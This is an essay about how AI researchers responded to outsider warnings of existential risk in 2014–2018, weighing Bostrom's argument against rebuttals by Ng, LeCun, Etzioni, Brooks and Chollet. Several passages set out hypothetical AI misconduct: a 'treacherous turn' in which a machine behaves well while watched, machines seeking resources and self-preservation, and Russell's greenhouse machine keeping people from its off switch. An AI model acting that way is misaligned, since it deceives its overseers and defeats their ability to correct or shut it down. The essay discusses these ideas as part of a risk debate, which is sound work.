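# How machine learning researchers reacted to outsider warnings about AI risk, 2014 to 2018

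## The warnings of 2014 to 2018 and the field that received them

Between 2014 and 2018, several famous people who had never done technical work on artificial intelligence (AI) warned that it might one day threaten humanity. The best known of these outsiders were the physicist Stephen Hawking, the entrepreneur Elon Musk, Microsoft's co-founder Bill Gates and the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. Practitioners, who did technical AI research in universities and companies, responded in very different ways. Some wrote rebuttals, some signed open letters and some began working on the problem themselves. Many of them worked in machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from data instead of following hand-written rules.

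The outsiders were worried about existential risk, which is a risk of human extinction or of permanent and drastic damage to humanity's future. They feared that superintelligence, a machine that greatly exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field, could cause such a catastrophe. No such machine existed. AI systems in 2014 mostly did one narrow task each, and artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can handle the range of tasks a human can, was still an aim. The outsiders wanted more safety research, meaning technical work on making AI systems do what people intend and remain under control. In those years, this research ranged from the reliability of ordinary software to the control of machines nobody knew how to build.

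### The warnings in order

The first warning was *Stephen Hawking*, an article published in The Independent on 1 May 2014 and prompted by the film *Transcendence*, then in cinemas. Hawking wrote it with the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. They argued that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction was potentially "our worst mistake in history". They named autonomous weapons as the near-term worry and economic dislocation as the next one. Further off, they saw no physical law that prevents matter from computing better than a brain does. They wrote that the world was treating AI roughly as if aliens had announced they would arrive in a few decades and we had replied that we'd leave the lights on. They asked for research, not a ban.

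The book-length case came that summer from Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*. Gates and Musk both recommended it.

On 24 October 2014, an audience member at an MIT aerospace symposium asked Musk about AI. He guessed that it was probably "our biggest existential threat" and said he was increasingly inclined to favour some regulatory oversight, Silicon Republic reported. His more widely repeated remark was that "with artificial intelligence we are summoning the demon", and he compared AI's makers to the man in the stories who is sure that his pentagram and holy water will control it (Kedmey, 2014, *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like ‘summoning the demon’*). On Twitter, he had already likened AI to nuclear weapons.

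Hawking followed in December, when an interviewer asked about the new software that helped him communicate, which used a basic form of AI. He answered that full AI "could spell the end of the human race" because such a machine would redesign itself ever faster, and humans, held back by slow biological evolution, could not compete. The BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind* also included a calmer view from Rollo Carpenter, who built the chatbot Cleverbot. Carpenter also expected full AI, within the next few decades, but he thought people would stay in charge of the technology for "a decently long time".

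In January 2015, many practitioners signed an open letter on AI research. On January 28, Gates took questions on Reddit. Engadget's *Bill Gates doesn't get why we're not worried about super intelligent AI* (2015) reproduced one of his answers: "I am in the camp that is concerned about super intelligence." He expected machines to take over many jobs first, without being superintelligent, which would be good if people managed it well. He expected them to become a worry a few decades later.

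Musk made his most developed statement to a meeting of American state governors on 15 July 2017. Morris (2017) reported in *Elon Musk Says Artificial Intelligence Is the ‘Greatest Risk We Face as a Civilization’* that Musk said regulators usually act after the harm, which would be too late with AI. Musk also argued that a regulator had to slow all companies, because if one slowed down alone, its shareholders would ask why a competitor was moving faster. He imagined an AI that raises the value of defence investments by starting a war through hacking and fake news.

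Musk's most quoted lines from 2014, and those of Hawking and Gates, were all replies to questions and a few sentences long. They contained very little argument for a practitioner to rebut, so anyone who wanted the argument had to read Bostrom.

### What Bostrom argued

Bostrom starts from the mathematician I. J. Good's idea of an "intelligence explosion". Designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine better than people at every such task could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. In Bostrom's account, the rate at which a system's intelligence grows equals the effort that goes into improving it divided by the difficulty of improving it further. While humans supply the effort, their number and skill limit growth. Past what he calls the crossover point, the system supplies most of the effort itself. Each gain then adds to the effort behind the next, so growth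 speeds up unless the difficulty rises just as steeply.

From there the case for catastrophe goes in three steps:

1. The first superintelligence may get so far ahead that no rival can stop it. Bostrom calls this a decisive strategic advantage. What happens afterwards depends on what the machine is trying to achieve.
2. Intelligence does not bring good values with it. More or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal (the "orthogonality thesis"). A machine that cares only about calculating the digits of pi is possible, and technically a lot easier to build than one that cares about human welfare.
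3. Very different goals call for the same means. Whatever a machine wants, it will usually do better by staying in operation, keeping its goal intact and acquiring resources (the "instrumental convergence thesis"). Human beings might get in its way, and they consist of usable atoms.

So extinction could easily result, even without malice. Bostrom presents this as a plausible default, admits that the reasoning has unresolved points, and says in his preface that many of the book's points are probably wrong.

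Bostrom argues that testing a machine first, as an engineer naturally would, can't show that it is safe. He describes a "treacherous turn": a capable machine with bad goals has reason to behave well while its makers are watching and could still switch it off, so good behaviour in testing is no evidence of good behaviour later. Giving the machine a sensible goal may not work either. If told to make us smile, it might paralyse our faces into permanent smiles, even if it understood that nobody meant this, because its goal is the one its programmers wrote and not the one they intended. If told to make exactly one million paperclips, it could always use more resources to check its count, since it can never be quite certain of it. In his view, people must have a working method of control before the machine becomes superintelligent.

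Bostrom's argument does not depend on superintelligence arriving soon. He writes that he is not claiming we are "on the threshold of a big breakthrough in artificial intelligence", and he said only that superintelligence was somewhat likely to arrive this century. Brundage (2015), in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a review of the book, complained that newspaper critics kept missing this. They cited the limits of current AI as a rebuttal, when the claim was that safety work should begin early because it might take decades. Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit devoted to the problem, made the same correction in the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence*. He wrote that he and Bostrom both expected "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) later than AI scientists tended to. The term comes from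 surveys, which define it in different ways. Muehlhauser used it to mean AI that matches or beats an ordinary person in the majority of human jobs.

Judging by the early reviews, the weakest part of the case was the claim that one project could gain a runaway lead. The economist Robin Hanson held that innovation is spread over many people and separate skills, so no single project could outrun the rest of the world. Katja Grace, a researcher who worked through the book in public, found little evidence that more money and effort reliably speed up technical progress. Brundage, who admired the book, agreed that it hardly settled the question.

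Bostrom also predicted how experts would come to dismiss the danger. In his scenario, earlier alarmists have repeatedly been wrong, smarter systems have been safer, and prestigious scientists have built careers on the technology. All of this would count against anyone who was still worried. The passage can be read as foresight, but it also gives readers a reason to discount expert disagreement before hearing it, and a practitioner might well have resented that.

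### The field in 2014

The warnings reached machine learning researchers during the best years their field had seen. Neural networks are programs built from layers of simple connected units that learn from examples. Their modern form dates from the 1980s, and many researchers had given up on them. From 2012, faster hardware and much more data made large networks with many layers work, an approach called deep learning. According to estimates in *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, 2023), the computing power behind leading systems doubled about every two years from 1960 to 2010, and then about every six months until around 2015.

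Companies invested in the field as these results appeared. Google bought the London start-up DeepMind in 2014 for about $500 million. Andrew Ng, who had taught AI at Stanford and built AI systems at Google, moved to the Chinese search company Baidu. The Cornell computer scientist Bart Selman wrote in slides for a talk that commercial interest from Google, Facebook and Baidu was on a scale the field had never seen (Selman, in *Intelligence Explosion*).

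Older researchers had seen enthusiasm for AI end in "AI winters", periods when funding and interest fell after promises went unmet. Bostrom himself describes two. The first began in the mid-1970s, when methods that had worked on toy problems failed on larger ones. The second followed the collapse, in the late 1980s, of a boom in "expert systems", programs that reasoned from hand-coded rules. Private investors then avoided anything labelled "artificial intelligence", and even academics stopped wanting the label on their work. Researchers who had lived through this could easily hear talk of demons as more of the old overselling, now applied to AI's dangers instead of its benefits. They also had a practical reason to dislike it, since inflated expectations had twice led to funding cuts.

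### Insiders who had said it first

Some of the people who warned about AI were researchers or had ties to the field, though the press liked to contrast famous worriers with experts who knew better. Two days after Gates's answer, *Popular Science* ran an article headlined "Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better". Russell, who wrote the May 2014 article with three others, is a practitioner and co-wrote *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the textbook from which much of the field learned the subject. He, Hawking and Tegmark all sat on the advisory board of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, one of the institutes their article praised (University of Cambridge, 2014). In his acknowledgements, Bostrom thanks Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, two of DeepMind's founders, and the neural network researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber, in the same list as Musk. Musk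 told the governors that he had access to the most advanced AI, and by then he had helped to start an AI laboratory, OpenAI.

Alan Turing, who laid the mathematical foundations of computing, raised the worry as early as 1951, in a passage that the AI researcher Yorick Wilks quoted in a lecture (Wilks (2019)). Turing asked where we would be if machines came to think better than we do. He thought the danger "can give us anxiety" even if we could keep the machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments.

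Nine years later the mathematician Norbert Wiener put the problem in engineering terms in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960). His example was a checkers program that learned from its own games and could beat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours. He argued that such machines act faster than people can follow, so by the time anyone understands what a machine is doing, it may be too late to stop it. He imagined a bottle factory, programmed for maximum output, that bankrupts its owner by making bottles that can't be sold. Bostrom's paperclip factory, which came more than forty years later, is the same idea on a larger scale. Good's passage on the intelligence explosion appeared in 1965, and he too attached a condition, that the machine be docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control.

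Legg, a working researcher in the 2000s, ended his doctoral dissertation, *Machine Superintelligence*, by saying that a superintelligent machine would come close to absolute power and that careful preparation might avert disaster. He and his co-founders later made an AI ethics board a condition of DeepMind's sale to Google, according to *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, a 2015 post by Scott Alexander on his blog Slate Star Codex. Alexander collected statements from ten prominent living researchers who took superintelligence or its risks seriously. He picked them because they had made such statements, so his list shows that some researchers were concerned but not how common they were. Bostrom thought they were rare, at least among the founders of AI, most of whom never considered that their work might carry risk.

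A panel on the long-term future of AI provides better evidence of what leading researchers thought before the warnings. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), convened it in 2008 with Selman as his co-chair. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, among them Ng, Oren Etzioni and Thomas Dietterich. They met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, which the chairs chose partly because molecular biologists had met there in 1975 to discuss the hazards of recombinant DNA.

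The panel's interim report (Horvitz and Selman, 2009, in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*) describes overall scepticism about an intelligence explosion and about any large-scale loss of control. It also records that AI researchers openly called the pace of progress somewhat disappointing. The group that handled long-term concerns suggested telling the public how unlikely the radical outcomes were. The panel still saw value in more research on understanding and verifying what complex systems might do, and some members wanted a proper definition of "intelligence explosion" so that people could study it. David McAllester, who according to Alexander chaired the discussion of long-term control, thought it inevitable that machines would one day design better versions of themselves, and called that an "incredibly dangerous scenario". Six participants presented the panel's work at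 the field's main international conference in July 2009 (programme of IJCAI's *Twenty-first International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence*, 2009).

Most of the scepticism that practitioners voiced in 2015 already existed in 2009, before Musk had made any well-known public statement about AI risk. The famous warnings did not create it, though they may have hardened it, softened it, or just drawn attention to it.

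### What help and harm would look like

If the endorsements helped safety research, we would expect practitioners to name Hawking, Musk or Bostrom when they explain why they took it up. We would also expect safety papers to start appearing at the main machine learning conferences, followed by jobs and money, and surveys to find more researchers who think the problem is important. The survey results could be skewed by non-response bias if the people who answered differ in opinion from those who did not.

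If the warnings did harm, the evidence would be different. Practitioners would dismiss the subject by pointing to who was talking about it. Vassilis Galanos calls such speakers "expanding experts", people whose prestige in one field carries over into another. Published rebuttals would address demons and killer robots but not Bostrom's three steps. Researchers interested in the subject might describe their work as something else or keep quiet, and that silence would be very hard to find in documents.

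A subject can gain money and recruits while its reputation among established researchers gets worse. Alexander described something like this. He recalled that around 2007, people told him to come back when anyone besides "random Internet crackpots" believed in AI risk. After Gates, Hawking and Musk spoke up, he said, people objected instead that no real expert believed in it. He was a partisan in the dispute, but it is believable that famous names made the subject respectable to the public while also giving practitioners a new reason to set it aside.

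It is harder to establish whether the warnings changed researchers' views than to describe how those views changed. A clean test would need a second machine learning community that had the same breakthroughs but no warnings from outsiders like Musk, and there isn't one. Technical progress probably drove both the warnings and the change in researchers' views. The May 2014 article cited self-driving cars, a computer's victory on the quiz show *Jeopardy!* and digital assistants like Siri as reasons to take AI seriously. Researchers saw the same progress up close, and could have changed their minds because of it even if every outsider had kept silent.

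Selman believed this had happened. About five years after the AAAI panel, he reported a change of sentiment among "a good fraction" of AI researchers. In 2009, he recalled, the warnings had come from outside the field and had struck the panel as too alarmist. He attributed the change mainly to machine perception, which had finally begun to work. Systems were starting to see and hear, so researchers could now use decades of older planning and reasoning methods that had assumed such input. He also listed deep learning, crowdsourced human-labelled data, large engineering teams and commercial investment, but not the famous warnings. This was one man's judgement, with no poll to support it, but he had seen both periods firsthand and had no obvious reason to play down the outsiders' influence.

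Historians of the subject give several causes for the growing interest in AI risk. Burden writes that the publicity around *Superintelligence* "may have contributed" to the later growth in research and funding, and says that both the book and deep learning drew people in. Nerlich's *Artificial intelligence and existential risk* (2023) found that English-language press coverage of AI and existential risk picked up from around 2017, some three years after Musk's and Hawking's warnings. She attributes the increase mainly to technical advances and growing ethical concern.

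Outsiders' influence on funding is easier to trace than their influence on researchers' views. Musk gave $10 million for safety research in 2015, and the money went to named projects, so it is clear without a comparison case that he paid for them. The evidence on whether outsiders changed researchers' minds is mostly what the researchers wrote before and after, and what they later remembered about their reasons.

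## Technical objections researchers published, and the replies

Practitioners began publishing rebuttals less than three weeks after Musk likened developing AI to summoning a demon. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, a former director of MIT's computer science and AI laboratory, told everyone to relax in November 2014. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, followed in December. Andrew Ng, by then chief scientist at Baidu, gave an interview in February 2015 that contained the most famous line of the dispute. Yann LeCun, the head of AI research at Facebook, gave his view in an email interview. Brooks published a much longer essay in September 2017, and François Chollet, the author of the popular deep learning library Keras, came last, at the end of that year.

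The warnings prompted some of this writing. Brooks complained about "high profile people who are in tech but not AI", and the University of Washington's *It's Time to Intelligently Discuss Artificial Intelligence* (2014) presented Etzioni's article as a refutation of Musk and Hawking. But the warnings did not necessarily produce the opinions, since Ng and Etzioni had both sat on the sceptical AAAI panel of 2009.

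A practitioner could deny the risk, arguing that very capable machines would not be dangerous or could not exist, or deny only the urgency, arguing that such machines might well be dangerous but were too far off to work on. A headline like "A.I. Researchers Know Better" covers either opinion, yet someone who denies only the urgency can accept nearly everything in Bostrom's book. Muehlhauser (2015), in *Replies to people who argue against worrying about long-term AI safety risks*, listed rebuttals of the critics and labelled each one with the points in dispute. He gave the label "Timelines" to six of the nine rebuttals he wrote himself, including those to Ng, Etzioni and LeCun. He was not neutral, but the critics' own words mostly support his labels.

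### Russell's version of the danger

On 14 November 2014 the website Edge published a talk by the computer scientist Jaron Lanier about the fears of Musk and Hawking, and invited replies. Stuart Russell, the textbook author who had co-written Hawking's article, gave the best short statement of what the critics had to answer. He complained that many contributors were attacking bad arguments, such as the idea that evil intent would spontaneously emerge in a computer, and ignoring the better arguments of Bostrom and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro.

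AI researchers try to build machines that make good decisions, meaning decisions whose expected outcomes score highly on an objective written by a human designer. Russell saw two problems with this, neither of which requires the machine to be conscious or malicious. The objective may not match what people really value, which is very hard to specify. And any sufficiently capable system will prefer to keep itself running and to acquire resources, because both help it succeed at its task.

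Russell then explained why a small omission in the objective can do a lot of damage. If a system controls *n* variables but its objective depends on only *k* of them, it will often push the rest to extreme values. For example, suppose a machine must divide 100 hectares between wheat and forest, and its objective counts only wheat. It will plant all 100 hectares with wheat, because forest has a weight of zero and the machine will give up any amount of it for the slightest gain in wheat. Russell compared the problem to the story of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for.

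In the toy case, the machine clears the forest only because the forest takes up land that could grow wheat. To get from "often undesirable" to "catastrophic", Russell must also assume that a very capable machine can affect so much of the world that most of what people care about ends up competing with its task. The outcome also depends on whether people can notice the mistake and rewrite the objective in time. Russell thought that a highly capable system connected to the internet could do something irreversible first. Much of the disagreement with practitioners was about whether there would be time to correct the mistake, though few of them put it that way.

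In *The Myth Of AI*, Lanier (2014) argued that society should control dangerous devices rather than worry about the algorithms that direct them. His example was cheap assassination drones made with 3-D printers. It makes no difference to the victims, he said, whether teenagers, terrorists or an AI sent the drones. This is sensible advice about drones, but it gives much less protection against the kind of system Russell described, which acts through ordinary screens and infrastructure that nobody can confiscate.

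### Ng and overpopulation on Mars

Ng compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars at least four times between 2015 and 2017. He explained his reasoning in full in Splinter's *The case against killer robots*. Hundreds of years from now, he said, people may have colonised Mars, and pollution there may be killing them. If someone asked how he could not care about this, he would answer that "it's just not productive to work on that right now."

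He supported this by comparing how machines and people learn. Translation systems had been trained on practically all the parallel English and Chinese text in the world, far more than a person could read in a lifetime, yet they still translated much worse than people who had seen a fraction of it. He concluded that human learning must work very differently and that human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms. In a Quora answer, which the Huffington Post reprinted as *Chief Scientist at Baidu, Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat*, he added that almost all the economic value of deep learning still came from supervised learning, in which people must first label the examples. He said everyone hoped for a breakthrough beyond that, but nobody could predict when one would come.

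Ng also thought the worry did harm. He wrote that fears of killer AI were already leading policy makers to spend resources on "a phantom" when the real problem was job losses. By March 2017 he was saying that hype about evil AI served to whitewash those losses, according to Stanford GSB (2017).

Most of these objections are to the urgency of the risk, not to its existence. Ng told Splinter that some AI might turn evil in hundreds or perhaps thousands of years, and in 2016 he again granted that robots might become intelligent some day (Higginbotham, 2016, *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*). He went further on Quora, where he wrote that he saw no "realistic path" to AI threatening humanity. He may have meant that there was no path from the methods of the day, which is what he told Splinter.

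In November 2016, Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe replied to Etzioni in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that Bostrom had never claimed the danger was near, so showing that it is distant does not refute him. This point applies equally to Ng. They asked whether we should ignore catastrophic risks just because most experts place them more than 25 years away, and wrote that by the same logic we should ignore climate change.

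The Mars comparison also relies on the conclusion it is meant to support. A Martian colony would fill up slowly and visibly, so its inhabitants could respond once they noticed the crowding. Bostrom and Russell were worried about a failure that might come with little warning and might not be reversible. A reader in the forum thread *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns* (2015) complained that Ng had picked a problem that would obviously be absurd to work on. Ng's own position is also in tension with itself, because if nobody can predict the next breakthrough, nobody can be very confident that the danger is hundreds of years away.

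Ng's claim about productivity still holds up as an argument about priorities, but not as an argument that the work was pointless. He said he did not know how to work usefully on the problem, which was reasonable for an engineer to say in 2015. Nobody knew what a superintelligent machine would look like, and research on the wrong design might have been worthless. Russell replied that household and office machines of quite modest intelligence would also need objectives that match what people want, so researchers could start with systems they already had. That seems right, and it is a good enough reason for some people to start, but it doesn't show that Ng should have been one of them or how much money the work deserved.

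### How much the Rutherford story proves

Russell used a story from physics to answer colleagues who thought advanced AI was centuries away, and he named Brooks as one of them. On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, perhaps the most eminent nuclear physicist alive, dismissed the idea of getting energy out of atoms as "moonshine". The next day Leo Szilard thought of the neutron-induced chain reaction. Russell concluded that the decisive idea can come within hours of an authority calling something impossible. He and Dafoe told the story again in 2016.

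The story does show that "I see no path" is weak evidence that none will appear soon, since a leading expert in 1933 could see no path to atomic energy and one turned up the following day. Ng relied on the same kind of evidence in his remark about a realistic path. Brooks partly conceded the point in 2017, when he quoted Arthur C. Clarke's law that a distinguished but elderly scientist who calls something impossible is very probably wrong. He admitted that he should probably be wary of it himself.

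Russell's story doesn't show how likely such a surprise is in AI. He picked a case in which the expert was badly wrong, and no one collects the cases in which an expert dismissed something as moonshine and was right. Controlled nuclear fusion, which Russell mentions at the end of the same text, is a less encouraging precedent, because by 2014 physicists had understood the principle for decades and still had no working power station. The story also doesn't show whether AI in 2014 was one idea or fifty ideas short of human-level intelligence.

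The hours in the story are also only the time between a remark and an idea, not a working device. By Russell's own dates, Szilard demonstrated the fission reaction that made the idea practical only in March 1939, more than five years later. A physicist who had begun to worry in September 1933 would have had time to do something. That timeline is less alarming than "hours" suggests, but it fits Russell's wider case quite well, since he wanted people to use whatever time there was.

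### LeCun on machines without drives

LeCun never doubted that intelligent machines would come. In February 2014, before Hawking's article, he said that they were "clearly a matter of time" (Piatetsky, 2014, *Part 2 of the Interview with Yann LeCun*), so the famous warnings cannot have given him that belief. But he disputed that such machines would want to harm anyone.

In Business Insider's *Here's what Facebook's artificial intelligence expert thinks about the technology's future*, Yann LeCun said he expected advanced AI to have emotions, which he regarded as the product of basic drives and anticipated rewards. He argued that humans come with drives such as jealousy, self-preservation and the desire to dominate, but machines have only the drives their builders give them. Builders have no reason to include the destructive ones, and they can include altruism instead. He thought Hollywood's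 murderous computers were caricatures of the worst in people. He also expected most AI to be specialised and have no emotions, like an autopilot that only drives a car.

Unlike Ng's comparison, this is an objection to the idea that the risk exists, or at least that it arises by default. LeCun also denied that the risk was urgent. He told *IEEE Spectrum* that some things are so far off that we can write science fiction about them but have no reason to worry yet, and in 2017 he still put human-level machines decades away (Castellanos 2017, *Facebook AI Chief Yann LeCun Says Machines Are Decades Away*).

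Russell's second problem answers the argument about drives, although he had not written it as a reply to LeCun. A machine does not need an instinct for self-preservation to preserve itself. Suppose its only task is to keep a greenhouse at 20 degrees. If someone switches the machine off, the greenhouse gets cold, so a machine that can plan ahead and knows about the switch has a reason to keep people away from the switch. Almost any other task would give it the same reason.

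LeCun could fairly answer that this describes a particular kind of machine, one that models its own future, can act on that model, and pursues only its goal for the greenhouse. An ordinary thermostat does none of this, and neither did any commercial AI system in 2015. He would also say that engineers can give the machine other drives that outweigh the task. But they would then have to specify altruism precisely enough that a very capable optimiser does not find a loophole in it, which is the problem Russell wanted researchers to work on. LeCun's objection works against the idea of jealous robots, which is how much of the public understood the danger, but it doesn't answer Russell because it assumes that engineers can solve this problem.

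### Etzioni on intelligence and autonomy

Etzioni replied to Musk and Hawking in an article on Medium. He wrote that the popular dystopian picture was wrong because "it equates intelligence with autonomy". He compared expecting AI to start pursuing its own purposes to expecting a calculator to start making its own calculations. He thought people confused intelligence with autonomy because they feared becoming irrelevant. He added that AI was at a very early stage, since no program could yet pass a fourth-grade science test.

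Etzioni made the same argument three years later, in an October 2017 lecture at Stevens Institute of Technology. By then he had a better example in AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that had beaten one of the world's best players at the board game Go in 2016. He said that AlphaGo did not know it had won, and called it a savant, a fancy calculator that analyses the possibilities in a very artificial game. It was intelligent in a narrow sense but not at all autonomous. He said we expect intelligence and autonomy to go together because the intelligence we know best is our own, and people have both.

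He was right that a system can be intelligent without being autonomous, but "autonomy" covers both choosing one's own goals and choosing the means to a goal set by someone else. AlphaGo never chose to play Go, but it did choose its moves, including moves its programmers could not have found. Russell's argument requires only that a machine choose its means. In his account, as in Norbert Wiener's bottle factory of 1960, the machine pursues precisely the goal that people gave it, and the harm comes from how it does so. Dafoe and Russell located the risk in an optimisation process "more intelligent than the humans who specified its objectives", which is a different problem from a machine inventing its own goals.

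Engineers also build autonomy in deliberately because it is useful, so the calculator is a poor guide to what companies will sell. The makers of self-driving cars were building in autonomy when Etzioni wrote. Scientific American noted in an article about self-improving AI that two recent systems that write software, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, can work independently.

Etzioni also argued that predictions of doom often overlook benefits such as fewer medical errors and car accidents. Dafoe and Russell replied that a nuclear engineer who studies meltdowns is not forgetting that electricity is useful, and that the prospect of cheap electricity is no reason to stop studying meltdowns.

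Etzioni's position was milder than these exchanges suggest. In October 2016, his message in Scientific American's *AI Is Not out to Get Us* was that AI had a long way to go before anyone should worry, which is an objection about urgency. When he published the survey of AI researchers that provoked Dafoe and Russell, he treated anything more than 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable horizon. A participant in a forum discussion of his 2014 article pointed out that he had co-written a well-known paper on long-term AI safety twenty years before. He denied the risk only when he distinguished intelligence from autonomy, and that argument doesn't succeed.

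### Brooks on tools and misjudged progress

Brooks knew better than most people how little a working robot understands, because his former company, iRobot, had made the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, for millions of homes. In Robohub's *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014), he described the Roomba as perhaps the robot with the most volition in the world. It comes out on schedule, finds its way around rearranged furniture, and circles over a dirty patch until its sensors no longer detect grit. But it does not know that humans or houses exist, or that it is cleaning a house, and it treats a person in its path like any other obstacle.

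Brooks thought it a mistake to worry about malevolent AI "anytime in the next few hundred years", and that with spectacular luck there might be a machine with the intentions of a lizard in thirty. He argued that a malevolent machine would need an intention to do harm, an understanding of people deep enough to outwit them, and hands or tools better than ours. Deep learning supplied none of these. It could sort pictures of cats from other pictures without any grasp of what a cat is, and it gave a machine no "wants". He did not expect faster computers to help much. People had built winged aircraft for over a century, but engineers had only recently made one land on a branch as a bird does, and they did it by working out the mathematics of stalling, not by adding computing power.

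Brooks's description of robots in 2014 is excellent, but it gives little support to his forecast of a few hundred years. He cited a report by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala on 95 predictions of human-level AI made since 1950. Experts had predicted no differently from non-experts, and forecasters in every period had tended to say that it was 15 to 25 years away. Brooks concluded that nobody knows and called the timescale "a completely open question", which makes his own forecast a guess too.

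Brooks (2017) tried to explain why so many predictions about AI go wrong, in an essay that described seven common errors. Several of them concern the pace of progress:

- People see a machine perform a task and credit it with the competence of a person who could do the same. A program that labels a photograph "people playing Frisbee in a park" could not say what shape a Frisbee is or whether a person can eat one. Brooks had already made this point in an answer for Edge (Brooks (2015), in *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise*).
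- People extend growth curves that are about to end. The storage on a $400 iPod doubled every year from 10 gigabytes in 2003 to 160 in 2007. At that rate it would have reached some 160,000 gigabytes by 2017, when the best iPhone had 256. Customers had enough room for their music and stopped asking for more.
- People forget how slowly equipment changes. New factories still ran on controllers introduced in 1968, and one large manufacturer of them aimed for three software upgrades every twenty years.

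Brooks described the success of deep learning as an isolated event, thirty years in the making, which nobody had seen coming. That is a good argument against assuming AI will progress steadily, but it is also an argument against confident forecasts that advanced AI is far away, because another unforeseen advance could come at any time. As one sign of how far AI had to go, he wrote in 2017 that no program could understand a page of computer code as well as a student one month into a first programming class. That no longer holds, and companies now sell programs that write software.

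The 2017 essay matters more than the first because Brooks took on the argument about misaligned values, which most critics had avoided. He quoted an unnamed researcher on the machine that turns everything into paper clips. He described the researcher as someone who wanted mathematical proof that AI systems share human goals and had just argued for it at a conference in Melbourne, which fits Russell. Brooks answered that no such machine could exist, because one clever enough to subvert human society in pursuit of a goal humans had set would also understand the trouble it was causing them.

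Brooks's argument confuses understanding what people want with caring about it. A machine could understand without caring, as Bostrom's example of the paralysed smiles was meant to show. Brooks does have the beginnings of a better argument, that if machines come to understand human intentions well, engineers might be able to make that understanding part of the goal. But somebody would have to work out how to do that and check that it had worked.

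Brooks's argument from gradual change is stronger. He expected the world to change a great deal before superintelligence arrived, unlike in films. Long before any machine wanted to be rid of us, there would be less intelligent machines that were merely annoying, then grumpy, then belligerent, and people would adjust the machines and their surroundings along the way. Engineers usually make things safe like this, and Russell did not really answer the argument in his short text. Bostrom's answer was the treacherous turn, in which the earlier machines might never show their hostility. Which of them is right depends on two questions that nobody could have settled in 2017: whether failures in weaker systems resemble those in later ones, and how much time passes between generations.

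Brooks's remaining points are weaker. The slowness of change in factories protects us only from a machine that has to rewire factories, and he himself observed that companies like Facebook change their software almost hourly. He also called mathematical proof of safety a vain hope, since large teams cannot prove even a 1,000-line program secure against hackers. He may well be right, but that is an objection to Russell's remedy, and the danger is greater if the remedy is unavailable. Brooks also remarked that people had lived with horses for thousands of years without a single theorem about them, but horses were never going to become more intelligent than people.

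In 2014, Brooks mainly denied that AI risk was urgent. In 2017, he also denied that misaligned values posed a risk, though he agreed that AGI is "of course" possible in principle.

### Chollet and the intelligence explosion

Chollet's essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion" also centred on time, and attacked I. J. Good's old conjecture about machines that rapidly improve themselves. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), quoted and answered the essay passage by passage in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017).

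Chollet began by denying that general intelligence exists. He cited the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no problem-solving method beats random chance when averaged over all possible problems. He argued that human and octopus brains are each specialized for their own species' way of life, and that neither is good at solving problems in general.

The no-free-lunch theorem is true but doesn't support this objection, as Yudkowsky showed with coins. If we know nothing about a coin's bias and have seen *M* heads and *N* tails, a rule due to Laplace puts the chance of heads on the next toss at (*M* + 1)/(*M* + *N* + 2). After four heads and no tails it gives tails one chance in six, and after 150 heads and 75 tails it gives heads about two in three. The rule soon does well with any biased coin and loses very little accuracy if the coin is fair. A person is more general still, and will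 notice a strict alternation of heads and tails that Laplace's rule misses. The theorem applies if every possible sequence is equally likely, in which case we could learn nothing about the next toss from a thousand heads in a row. Our world has patterns, so some methods are more general than others. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson called the theorem trivial and was annoyed to see anyone use it to set limits on AI.

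Chollet next argued that if brains were what mattered, people with extraordinary IQs would solve the unsolvable and take over the world, which they don't. Aaronson replied by naming von Neumann, Newton and Einstein. Yudkowsky addressed the argument more directly, replying that all human brains are nearly the same size and design, so the differences among them tell us little about a machine that thinks a million times faster. Likewise, no one should have inferred from the cleverest chimpanzee's failure to build a rocket that humans couldn't build one.

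In the strongest part of the essay, Chollet argued that AI is the product of a whole civilisation, with its books, computers and institutions, rather than of individual brains. When one part of such a system improves, he argued, another part becomes the bottleneck. He wrote that scientists have been improving their tools for centuries, yet scientific progress is still "measurably linear", with physics advancing about as much between 1950 and 2000 as in the previous half-century.

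In Bostrom's formula, intelligence grows at a rate equal to effort divided by difficulty. If the effort going into improvement rises in proportion to intelligence, *I*, the pattern of growth depends on difficulty. If difficulty stays constant, then d*I*/d*t* = *cI* for some constant *c*, and growth is exponential. If difficulty also rises in proportion to *I*, then d*I*/d*t* = *c*, and growth is linear. If difficulty falls as intelligence rises, growth is faster than exponential. Chollet was in effect claiming that difficulty rises in proportion to effort, so self-improvement produces linear growth.

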